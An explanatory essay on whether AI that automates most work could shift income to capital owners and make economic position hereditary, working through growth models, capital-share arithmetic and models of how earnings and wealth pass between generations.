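# Could Transformative AI Freeze Social Mobility and Create a Hereditary Class Structure?

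## What it would mean for AI to freeze social mobility

Social mobility is the movement of people and families between positions in a society, usually levels of income or wealth, either within one lifetime or from parents to children. In industrial economies most people live mainly on what they earn from work, and parents can't leave a job to their children the way they can leave a house or shares. Children do inherit advantages that help them earn, such as schooling and contacts, but they still have to do the earning, and some rise or fall as a result. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work and so changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, could remove this source of mobility. If machines do the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and owners can leave what they own to their children. A family's position might then stay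 the same from one generation to the next.

### How the question became a live debate

Most people now encounter this question through the phrase "permanent underclass". The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal coined "underclass" in 1963, when people were worried about automation, as michael-dean-k recounts in *Notes on the permanent underclass*. By the 1980s the word's meaning had changed. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the economist Isabel Sawhill's 1989 list of the underclass's hallmarks, which included violent crime, drug abuse and joblessness.

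The AI version goes back to December 2024, when Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, published an essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Laine's essay among those that inspired the meme.

Laine assumes AI that can do almost everything people are now paid to do. Talent is hard to buy today because rich backers often can't tell who is good, good people are scarce, and many of them won't work for the highest bidder. Laine gives the example of Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started earlier than Elon Musk's SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. By contrast, an AI that does research could be run in as many copies as a buyer can pay for. Money would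 therefore buy results much more easily, and people without money would lose their main way of getting ahead. States would also lose a reason to look after their citizens, since a state that does not need workers gains little by educating its people.

Laine thinks governments might well pay everyone a universal basic income (a regular cash payment without conditions) and that AI could make it generous, so the essay does not predict poverty. In the good case, Laine imagines a society like Norway, but richer and more unequal, where hardly anyone's social position changes. In the bad case, whoever held capital when AI took over the work becomes a permanent aristocracy. Laine doubts that voters would reduce the inequality, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced it. Laine later added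 a note that many readers had taken the essay to be about inequality between people, when its main point was states' weakening incentives.

People in the technology industry picked up the phrase "permanent underclass" over 2025, and an article by Kyle Chayka in *The New Yorker* brought it to readers outside the industry, according to Pulsar's social media analysis *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the best-known economic version of the idea at the end of that year. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions", as Fortune (2026) reported. By September the inequality scholar Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman had joined the discussion with an essay that Milanović (2026) titled *The End Of Upward Mobility*.

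The journalist Jasmine Sun brought the phrase "permanent underclass" to a general audience in *The New York Times* in April 2026. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, a conversation with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun described a world where class positions stay "frozen in time" because workers have nothing left to sell. Sun also called the idea "a meme and a hyperbole" and did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed it. The vast majority of Sun's industry contacts did expect AI to widen inequality and reduce mobility by default. Sun gives a good reason to discount their view, which is that many of them judge all work by coding. Coding is unusually easy to automate because the context is on the computer and anyone can check whether the program runs. In the *Times* essay, excerpted in Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun reports that most economists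 and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario.

Alexander has a different objection. He thinks the meme plays on the fears of well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about being merely comfortable while others become oligarchs. He also thinks the oligarchs are unlikely to win, and that everyone else will be fine even if they do. Laine could accept much of that and still be horrified, because the two are talking about different quantities, which it helps to define.

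### Income, wealth and who gets paid

Income is what a household receives over a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. A young doctor who earns $200,000 a year but has $250,000 of student debt and no savings has a high income and negative wealth. A retired farmer with $40,000 a year and land worth $2 million has a low income and high wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the share of Americans with zero or negative wealth at about a quarter. Capital is wealth used in production, such as factories, data centers, software, and buildings, along with the shares that represent them.

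Suppose a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power. It pays $65 to its staff, and $35 goes to whoever owns the ovens and the shop. The labor share is 65% and the capital share is 35%. A country's income can be divided the same way, and in rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20% to 40%.

Whether AI pushes it higher depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers replace labor with capital when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and labor's share goes up because the pay rise outweighs the switch to machines. If firms use 20% more, the elasticity is 2 and labor's share falls. Economists call labor and capital gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

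The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For income, it equals the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

### Five families

Absolute mobility is whether children end up with higher real incomes than their parents had, while relative mobility is how loosely a child's position in the income distribution is tied to the parents' position. A society can have high absolute mobility with no relative mobility, or the reverse.

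Economists mostly use two numbers to measure relative mobility. The intergenerational elasticity is the percentage difference in children's income associated with a 1% difference in parents' income. At 0.5, parents who earn four times the typical income have children who earn, on average, about twice the typical income. If the same figure held for the next generation, the grandchildren would earn about 1.4 times the typical income. At 0, parents' income does not predict children's income. *Social Mobility in Western Countries* (Nybom, Rodríguez Mora and Salvanes, 2026) measures relative mobility as one minus this elasticity. The rank-rank slope uses income ranks instead of dollar amounts. It is how many percentiles higher children rank, on average, for each percentile higher their parents rank.

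Take five families, with yearly incomes in thousands of dollars after inflation, and three possible futures for their children.

| | Parents | Children: same order | Children: new order | Children: same order, smaller gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 20 | 60 | 180 | 134 |
| Family B | 40 | 120 | 60 | 190 |
| Family C | 60 | 180 | 300 | 232 |
| Family D | 80 | 240 | 120 | 268 |
| Family E | 100 | 300 | 240 | 300 |
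| Gini coefficient | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Children richer than their parents | | all | all | all |
| Rank-rank slope | | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Intergenerational elasticity | | 1 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

In the "same order" future, every income triples. Family A's children live as well as family C's parents did, but no family has changed place. Alexander's reassurance and Laine's complaint both hold in this future. The "new order" future has the same growth and the same Gini coefficient, but the middle family's child is now the richest of the five. If the gaps shrink but the order stays the same, inequality falls by almost half, and still no family changes place.

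### The argument in five claims

The case that AI would fix families in place breaks down into five claims:

1. AI replaces labor as well as assisting it.
2. Income therefore moves from workers to owners of capital.
3. A small share of families holds most of the capital.
4. Capital passes to heirs more reliably than earning power does.
5. Neither churn, the replacement of old fortunes by new ones at the top, nor policy undoes this.

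The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Whether AI replaces or assists a worker depends partly on who uses it. In Sun's example, an image generator helps a design firm's senior designer sketch more ideas and makes the junior designer, who drew the blog illustrations, unnecessary. City Journal rejects the idea of a permanent underclass on the usual ground that human wants have no limit, so workers displaced by machines find other jobs. Sun answers that more demand for goods and services need not raise demand for workers if AI learns the new tasks faster than people can retrain. The main question seems to be whether a large body of necessary work will remain that machines can't do. As long as it does, children without property can still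 sell their labor.

Income can shift toward capital well before machines do all the work. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) expects the AI boom to slow wage growth and possibly lower real wages, without causing mass unemployment, adding to a decline in labor's share of income that had already begun. In a more extreme case, one paper in a conference volume has labor's share approaching zero even though people keep some economic role, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. A much smaller shift, such as a ten-point fall in labor's share, would leave most families living on wages, so most of the ordinary ways of moving up or down would remain.

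The argument depends on ownership being concentrated, as it plainly is today. If each of the five families owned a fifth of the machines, a capital share of 100% would give them identical incomes.

The claim about heirs explains how inequality could become hereditary. A surgeon can leave her children shares, but not her job. She can pay for good schools, and Nybom and colleagues describe many other ways parents help their children, from parenting to job contacts. But money alone does little to build skill, and experiments that give extra income to randomly chosen families often find little or no effect on children's development. At a 5% return, a woman with $1 million in inherited shares and a $40,000 salary has $90,000 a year, less than an engineer with no shares who earns $120,000. If all wages fell to a tenth and the return doubled, the heir would have $104,000 and the engineer $12,000.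 Talent would still affect income slightly, but it would no longer determine who ranks higher.

Some heirs squander fortunes or split them among siblings, and some founders never pass them on. Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Fortune reports. Wealth persistence is the share of a family's wealth advantage that remains in the next generation, and the argument holds only if that share is high.

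Some people who expect wider gaps still expect movement between classes. The software writer swyx grants that an underclass will exist but calls it "very low agency thinking" to believe it will be permanent, because AI also gives people without money new ways to climb. Laine agrees about today's tools, which let small teams start companies with few employees, but thinks the effect will reverse once investors can run hundreds of AI-staffed start-ups without looking for a founder. Governments can respond by taxing capital or inheritances, or through universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in productive assets. A basic income, which gives only cash, could end poverty in the five-family world without changing the families' order.

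### What would count as a freeze

Inequality describes how income or wealth is distributed at one moment, so one year's records are enough to measure it. A society that raffled off a single enormous fortune every generation would have a Gini coefficient near 1 and complete relative mobility. A rise in the Gini coefficient after AI spreads would therefore not by itself show that mobility had fallen. Among rich countries, the more unequal ones usually do have less mobility, a relationship known as the Great Gatsby curve, but Nybom and colleagues find that a few large unequal countries, including the United States, Britain and Italy, account for most of the pattern.

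Low relative mobility takes two generations to observe. If AI froze mobility, the intergenerational elasticity or rank-rank slope would climb toward 1, but researchers have to wait until the children are well into their careers to measure either one. Nybom and colleagues, for example, use sons aged 30 to 55. A child born in 2026 turns 30 in 2056. Until then, nobody can directly measure whether AI froze that child's generation, so current evidence has to come from models, from the past, and from testing the argument's separate claims.

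A hereditary class in the strict sense is narrower still, because what a family owns must fix its children's position at birth. Some hereditary divisions rest on law. China's household registration system, the hukou, classes people as rural or urban and ties schooling and health care to their home district. With transformative AI, ordinary property and inheritance would be enough to create a hereditary class. A high rank-rank slope would not prove that one exists, because the slope can also be high when doctors' children become doctors through skill.

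A low rank-rank slope would not rule out a freeze either. Suppose 5% of families own everything and never lose it, trading places only among themselves, while the other 95% live on slightly different stipends that are reshuffled at random each generation. No family ever moves between the two groups, yet the slope is about 0.14, which looks like a very mobile society because, for almost everyone, parents' rank predicts almost nothing about their children's rank. The intergenerational elasticity also reflects the size of the gaps, so it would be near 1 if the owners were rich enough. The more direct test is to measure how many children of non-owners become owners and how many children of owners drop out, over two or more generations, and whether anything they do in their own lives changes the odds.

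## Growth models: when income shifts from workers to owners

No economy has yet run on AI labor, so the claim that this would shift income from workers to owners rests on growth models. These are sets of equations that link an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology. The models disagree widely, mostly because they assume different things about how easily machines can replace workers.

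### How one number splits the income

Economists often squeeze a whole economy into one formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write it as

Y = A · (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of technology. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production. The exponent ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

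If firms compete, a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, and a worker earns what one more worker would add. Taking derivatives of the formula gives both amounts:

r = α·A^ρ·(Y/K)^(1 − ρ) and w = (1 − α)·A^ρ·(Y/L)^(1 − ρ)

Owners as a group receive r × K, and workers receive w × L. Divide one by the other, and A and Y cancel:

capital share / labor share = (α/(1 − α)) · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

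Suppose capital's share starts at one third, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share falls to about 5%. If σ is 1, the exponent is 0 and the shares don't change. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises by a factor of the square root of ten, to 1.58, and capital's share rises to about 61%.

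| σ | Capital share | Output per worker | Average wage | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% → 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% → 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 0.22 |
| 2 | 33% → 61% | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 0.54 |

When σ is 0.5, owners' income falls to a fifth of its old level even though they have ten times as many machines. Wages rise in all three cases. Even when labor's share of income falls from 67% to 39%, workers earn 70% more because output per worker triples.

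Autor and Kausik find the same thing in historical data. They estimate that labor's falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. The figure is less certain than the principle, because the effect in their equation depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change it.

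In this formula, accumulating capital never lowers the average wage. Showing how a change in machines' capabilities can lower it requires a different kind of model.

### Piketty, before and after AI

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that, unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. If a family's fortune earns 5% a year and the family spends a fifth of that return, the fortune grows by 4% a year. In an economy growing at 2%, it doubles relative to total income in about 35 years.

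The shorthand r > g means that the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, still counts r > g as a powerful force for inequality. He also thinks equally powerful institutions can overcome it, and he sees a long movement toward equality since the late eighteenth century.

Growing fortunes raise owners' share of income only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong to assume it has been. Capital per worker has grown enormously over the centuries while capital's share stayed roughly level, which would be a strange coincidence if σ were far above 1. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that they did not have machines that could do the same work as people. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots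 that could do the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. Growth would also have sped up if machines could have multiplied without needing more people to run them.

According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's evidence comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, when capital was low relative to output and its share of income also dipped. They respond that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the pattern may reverse after correcting for depreciation and housing. Most direct estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, are also below 1.

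All of this counts against Piketty only while machines need people to work with them. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to end that need, so a new robot would no longer lose value for lack of a worker. Capital would then become a gross substitute for labor, and its share of income would climb toward 100%. This requires every job to have a machine-made alternative that customers accept as a reasonable replacement, but machines don't have to do every job. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

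In a reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds a rising capital share plausible but doubts it would reach 100%. As long as workers still earn something, capital's share can approach 100% only if capital grows without limit. But savers will add machines only while a new one earns enough to cover wear and obsolescence, plus the 3% to 5% a year that people want in return for postponing spending.

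In the σ = 2 example, income per machine falls as machines per worker increase, but it levels off at a third of its starting value. Suppose a machine first earns 15% of its price each year and owners need at least 8% to keep investing. Income per machine would level off at 5%, so investment stops when it has fallen to 8%. By then, capital per worker is about eleven times its starting level and capital's share of income is 62.5%. If machines had earned 30% at first, income per machine would never fall below 10%, so investment would never stop and labor's share would fall toward zero.

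Albrecht adds that fast progress makes last year's chips obsolete sooner. With depreciation at 30%, machines would have to earn about 33% a year forever. Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. So once σ is above 1, the dispute is about how productive machines remain when they are already abundant.

### Models built from tasks

A single σ for the whole economy doesn't show how AI would take over one kind of task after another. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain limit, which rises every year, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other (σ between them is 0.5 in the simulations), so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output.

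As machines become able to do more tasks, wages rise at first because each hour of human work has more machine work to go with it. Later, wages fall because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. In one example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and very strong complementarity, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% before machines can do every task. After that fall, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

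Investment pushes the other way, since more machines make the remaining human work scarcer. On the paper's parameters, wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks annually, and by 18% a year if they take over 9%. Past 9%, wage growth slows, and past 18% wages collapse. In the zone between, wages rise while labor's share shrinks toward zero. (The paper prints "converges to one" for this case, but wages there grow more slowly than output.)

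Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | Human tasks | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remainder go each year | Grows about 2% a year, like output | Slips a little |
| AGI in 20 years | None left after year 20 | Rises slightly, collapses before year 20, then stays flat | Heads to zero |
| AGI in 5 years | None left after year 5 | Collapses after about 3 years, then stays flat | Heads to zero |
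| Burst of automation | Many go quickly, a long tail remains | Collapses, then grows again from about year 9 | Falls, then steadies |

With the paper's parameters, the wage falls from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after full automation, about 36% of its starting level, while output doubles roughly every four years. Growth is this fast because of the assumption that, after full automation, a unit of capital produces half its own value each year. With Albrecht's 30% depreciation in place of the paper's 10%, the same formula still gives growth of 8% a year, so obsolescence alone would not preserve labor's share here. The wage collapse makes nobody poor in the model because one representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, but it would make people poor in an economy where a quarter of them own nothing.

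Labor's share of income also goes to zero in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), but wages fare better. Growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, can stay fixed as the economy grows. If AI can do any work given enough computing power ("compute"), and compute keeps growing, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. People can still work, but they earn no more than it would cost to run the computers that could replace them. If that cost is $30,000 a year for an accountant, the accountant earns $30,000, however large the economy becomes.

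The shift could be slow. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain performs, eight billion people are equivalent to 80,000 to 8 million times today's computing capacity. That capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times before people's share of total compute, human and machine, fell below half. The shift would happen sooner if AI needed less compute than a brain does.

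Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI cannot be lower than before it. If workers could do better with the old methods, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce more there, but an economy that already uses its resources efficiently has no such gains left to make. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers gain. The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, and they point out that going from today's partial automation to full automation might leave workers worse off.

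In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is 0.50, the same as with no automation at all. Restrepo's guarantee therefore holds, but pay still falls by almost two thirds from its current level.

Both papers have a more optimistic variant in which AI also does research. Technology then keeps improving, and wages grow with it, possibly without limit, but labor's share of income still goes to zero.

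*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which output needs physical capital (factories, robots, data centers) and thinking to direct it. People or AI can supply the thinking, and the three main scenarios differ in how far AI can think without people.

- AI as a tool. People remain necessary, and because software improves faster than human ability, human thinking becomes the scarce ingredient. Labor's share settles at a stable level, and with a stable share, average pay rises with output.
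- Partial automation. AI does some essential tasks alone, and people move into the others. Labor's share ends up at the same level as when AI is a tool, but the owners of AI may take a large slice for longer on the way. People doing essential work that is hard to automate probably earn much more, and people whose whole job AI can do earn only what the AI would cost.
- Full automation. Labor's share goes to zero. So does the share going to AI software, because software can run on whatever hardware exists and hardware becomes the scarce thing. The owners of physical capital take nearly all income. The framework does not fix the level of wages, but with pay tied to the cost of AI, it could fall a long way as AI gets cheaper.

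In the full-automation case, each person's share of income comes to match their share of capital, and capital is distributed far more unequally than earning power.

### Will some human work stay essential?

A common objection to the prediction that labor's share of income will fall to zero is that work machines can't do becomes scarce and therefore expensive, so workers as a group could be better off than they are now. Nobody in this debate really disputes this mechanism, and Trammell and Patel say labor's share could even rise if labor remained a bottleneck. They disagree with the optimists about whether any such work will last.

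*Moravec's paradox* is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses it to state when human labor lasts in Restrepo's framework. If compute grows forever, human labor lasts only if no amount of compute can do at least one essential physical task. If compute levels off, the task only has to be too expensive to automate.

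*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different bottleneck, the cost of having people check AI's work. In its account, unverified AI labor produces counterfeit value that reduces the capital stock. The need for human checking protects workers only as long as AI cannot do the checking.

There is some evidence that tasks can remain unautomated long after automating them becomes feasible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which human labor stays cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating halves every year.

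Even a lasting bottleneck might do little for social mobility. In Korinek and Suh's model with workers of different skill levels, wages can rise without limit for an ever smaller group who can do the hardest tasks, while everyone else's pay falls to the return on a machine. Labor's share of income could stay high, but a child from a family without property could move up only if joining that group depended on training rather than inborn talent or expensive schooling.

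### Will people pay for a human?

Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to see human struggle. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society might keep for people even after machines could do them. They find that wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor for the sake of that touch. Where people do keep the work, his model caps their pay at what a good enough machine version would cost. Korinek and Suh also have doubts. If AI judges became clearly fairer, leaving cases to human judges might become hard to defend, and people might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one.

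I think most readers would find Restrepo persuasive about doctors and much less so about sport, but the argument doesn't depend on any one job.

 

The outcome depends on whether spending on human services keeps up as machine-made goods become plentiful, which the formula for income shares can also describe. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on human services, and machine output rises a hundredfold while the hours of human service stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between human services and machine-made goods is 0.5, human services end up with 92% of all spending, a larger share than labor gets today, but if it is 2, they end up with about 1%.

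Trammell and Patel expect the high number to be correct. Thompson and colleagues counter that people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education as they grow richer. Restrepo's model assumes that this doesn't happen. People mostly provide these services now, but AI may eventually provide them too, so past spending doesn't show which view is right.

### Could land and energy take the income?

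Machines need space, minerals and power, and the supply of land is fixed. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that takes 10% of output, wages do worse. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so saving is no longer worthwhile and investment falls behind automation. With the paper's usual parameters, the wage ends at 0.14, compared with 0.50 after full automation without the fixed resource.

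Restrepo concedes that his guarantee about wages does not hold if other resources are scarce, because a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. Workers who rent could still be worse off, however, because the gains could go to landowners.

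Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, with few signs of growth. They expect it to approach 100% only once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. This share also depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources. Korinek and Suh set this elasticity at 1, which holds the resource share at 10% by construction. If the elasticity is lower, the owners of land and energy take a growing share of income as machines multiply, at the expense of the owners of machines. Workers gain nothing from this shift, and parents can leave land to their children as easily as company stock.

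## Models of family fortunes: when positions become hereditary

If income shifts from workers to owners, a family's economic position will depend on how much of its wealth reaches the children. Most growth models leave out families, so economists track them with other models, in which parents pass on earning power and property separately. The two behave very differently from one generation to the next.

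### Why earning power drifts back to the average

The standard account comes from Becker and Tomes (1994), in *Human Capital and the Rise and Fall of Families*, a paper that first appeared in 1986. Every child starts with an endowment, a mix of genes and family culture that helps with earning later on:

child's endowment = a + h × parent's endowment + luck

The term a covers what a whole generation shares, and the number h, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly endowments pass down. If h is 0.5 and a mother's endowment is 40 points above average, her children's will be about 20 points above and her grandchildren's about 10.

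Parents then spend money on the child's skills. Each extra dollar of schooling adds less than the last, so parents who could borrow against a child's future pay would keep spending until schooling returned no more than ordinary assets. Equally gifted children would then get the same schooling whatever their parents earned. But lenders won't accept a child's future pay as security, so poor parents stop too early, while rich parents pay for all the schooling that is worthwhile and leave the rest of their money to the child as assets.

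Becker and Tomes thought, based on the studies they had, that the persistence of earnings was probably no higher than 0.4. At that rate, a family that earns twice the average has children 40% above it, grandchildren 16% above and great-grandchildren about 6% above. Solon (2018) compares this estimate with the historian Gregory Clark's claim that 0.7 to 0.8 of a family's underlying status persists in every society, whatever its government does. At 0.75, the same advantage would take nearly ten generations to shrink to 6%.

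Becker and Tomes found that property can keep families unequal for longer than earnings do, because parents who expect their child to earn less than they did can leave more money to make up the difference. If families could borrow and lend freely across generations, earnings would still drift toward the average, but living standards would not. Becker and Tomes considered this unrealistic because parents can't leave debts to their children, nobody knows the future, richer parents have more children, and the children of the rich often marry people poorer than themselves. Family size and marriage would still pull living standards toward the average in an economy without jobs.

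The economist Gary Solon, in *A Model of Intergenerational Mobility Variation over Time and Place*, turned the part about skills into a formula for the intergenerational elasticity. Write λ for how strongly endowments pass down and q for the effect of parents' income through spending on skills. Then

elasticity = (q + λ) / (1 + qλ)

q is higher when schooling builds more skill and when employers pay more for skill, and lower when governments direct more of their spending to poor children. With q at 0.25 and λ at 0.2, the elasticity is 0.43. If AI at first raised the return to skill by a quarter, the elasticity would rise to 0.54 for the next generation and then settle at 0.48.

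If AI later made skill worthless, q would fall to 0 and the elasticity to 0.2. Pay gaps would also vanish, so all families in Solon's model would become equal. They would be equal only because Solon assumes, for simplicity, that parents leave no financial assets, and those assets are what would still matter.

Solon's jump in the elasticity also assumes that the same skills remain well paid. Jan Stuhler and a co-author find that when the relative pay of different skills changes, mobility rises at first and then declines over the following generations. Mobility could therefore be high in the first generation to grow up with AI and still freeze later.

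### Marriage and the division of estates

Property follows other rules. Blinder (1973), in *A Model of Inherited Wealth*, remarked that economists had paid almost no attention to how the distribution of inheritances comes about. In Blinder's simplified society, as *Inheritances, social classes, and wealth distribution* (2021) describes it, every family has one boy and one girl, and the outcome depends on who inherits and who marries whom. Suppose a couple's wealth W grows by a factor G over a generation and the two children share it equally. A child then marries someone whose parents had wealth S, and the new couple has

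G × (W/2 + S/2)

If the spouse's parents were equally rich, S equals W and the new couple has G × W, because the spouse's inheritance replaces the half of the estate that went to other heirs. If people marry at random, S on average equals the mean fortune, and only half of the family's advantage survives.

Suppose a couple has $9 million, the average couple has $1 million, and wealth does not grow. Each of their two children inherits $4.5 million. If their descendants always marry equally rich spouses, each couple in the family has $9 million. If they marry at random, their spouses bring $0.5 million on average, and the family's couples average $5 million in the next generation, then $3 million, then $2 million. More generally, if the wealth of the two spouses' parents has a correlation of m, the share of the family's advantage over the average that survives each generation is (1 + m)/2.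 Persistence of 0.8 requires a correlation of 0.6, and persistence of 0.95 requires 0.9.

The number of children a family has affects its relative wealth only if other families have more or fewer. If every family had four children instead of two, the average inheritance would halve, but no family would lose ground to another. Cowell and Van de Gaer (2025), in *Condorcet was wrong, Pareto was right*, drop the usual assumption that every family has two children and find that differences in family size are the main influence on the long-run shape of the wealth distribution.

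Under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits everything and daughters bring nothing to a marriage, his household keeps the whole fortune whoever he marries, and his siblings drop out of the class. *Primogeniture, Equal Sharing, and the U.S. Distribution of Wealth* (Menchik, 1980) found from estate records that American parents mostly divide their wealth equally. *Unequal inheritances on the rise as families change* (CoBS Insights, 2023) reports on a newer study, based on a survey of more than 24,000 Americans over 50, which found that equal division is still the dominant pattern in simple families, but that there is substantial inequality where there are stepchildren or children out of contact. Some children in those families keep more of their parents' position than the equal-shares formula implies, and others keep much less.

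The formula treats marriage as a match between two inheritances, which isn't quite how people choose. In *Marriage, Assortative Mating and Wealth Inequality*, Fagereng, Guiso and Pistaferri use records covering the whole population of Norway and find that people match on their own wealth and the returns they earn on it, not on their parents' wealth. So today someone who has made money without inheriting any has a chance of marrying someone wealthy. If nobody could earn money, though, personal wealth would be almost all inherited, and matching on it would pair heirs with heirs.

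### What a larger capital share adds

To see how the two kinds of inheritance combine, suppose every family has income from both labor and capital, and its position in one is independent of its position in the other. Suppose also that persistence is 0.4 for earnings and 0.8 for wealth. Wealth is also more unequal, so assume its standard deviation is 1.5 times its average, compared with 0.8 times for earnings.

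The persistence of total income is then an average of 0.4 for labor and 0.8 for capital, weighted by how much each source contributes to the differences between families. With a capital share of 0.3, labor contributes 0.7² × 0.8² = 0.31 and capital 0.3² × 1.5² = 0.20. Capital accounts for 39% of the differences, so total persistence is 0.4 + 0.39 × 0.4 = 0.56. With a capital share of 0.6, capital accounts for 89% of the differences and persistence is 0.76.

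The same sum with other values for the persistence of wealth gives:

| Capital share of income | Wealth persistence 0.5 | Wealth persistence 0.8 | Wealth persistence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Most of the effect occurs well before full automation. In the middle column, raising the capital share from 0.3 to 0.6 produces about four fifths of the total increase. But a higher capital share can raise persistence only up to the persistence of wealth itself. At a persistence of 0.8, the great-grandchildren of a family with twice the average income are still 51% above average, compared with 17% at 0.56. After ten generations at 0.8, the advantage falls to about 11%. A freeze would require wealth persistence close to 1, which is well above most measured values.

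The assumption that earnings and wealth are independent is wrong, because well-paid people own more and rich parents buy better schooling. Allowing for that would change the figures in the upper rows but not in the bottom row, where nobody has earnings.

### What would push wealth persistence toward 1

Saving from wages is what pulls fortunes together today. In Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, the basic equation for a family that saves a fraction s of its income is

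growth of wealth per person = s × (wage / wealth) + s × return − growth in family size

Suppose two families each earn $60,000 in wages, save a tenth of their income and get a 5% return on their wealth. One owns $60,000 and the other owns $6 million. Leaving family size aside, saving from the return adds 0.5% a year to both fortunes, while saving from wages adds another 10% to the small one and 0.1% to the large one. The relative gap therefore narrows, and Stiglitz shows that if all families have the same wage, they end up equally rich. If the wage falls to zero, both fortunes grow by 0.5% a year, and one stays a hundred times the size of the other.

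The young have the most to lose, because they have had no time to save. Trammell and Patel point out that each new generation today gets most of its wealth by saving from its pay. Its retirement savings buy machines that raise the next generation's wages. They cite a 2012 model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which machines instead replace young workers and lower their pay. The young then save less and own less, and later generations can end up poorer than earlier ones even though the machines are better. Trammell and Patel expect inequality between age groups to grow enormously unless parents start handing over wealth long before they die.

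They also expect a child's wealth to depend only on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they pass on, and no longer on upbringing or genes. If everyone also had the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and suffered no losses, income inequality would settle at a high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, compared with a record high of 0.63 for any country.
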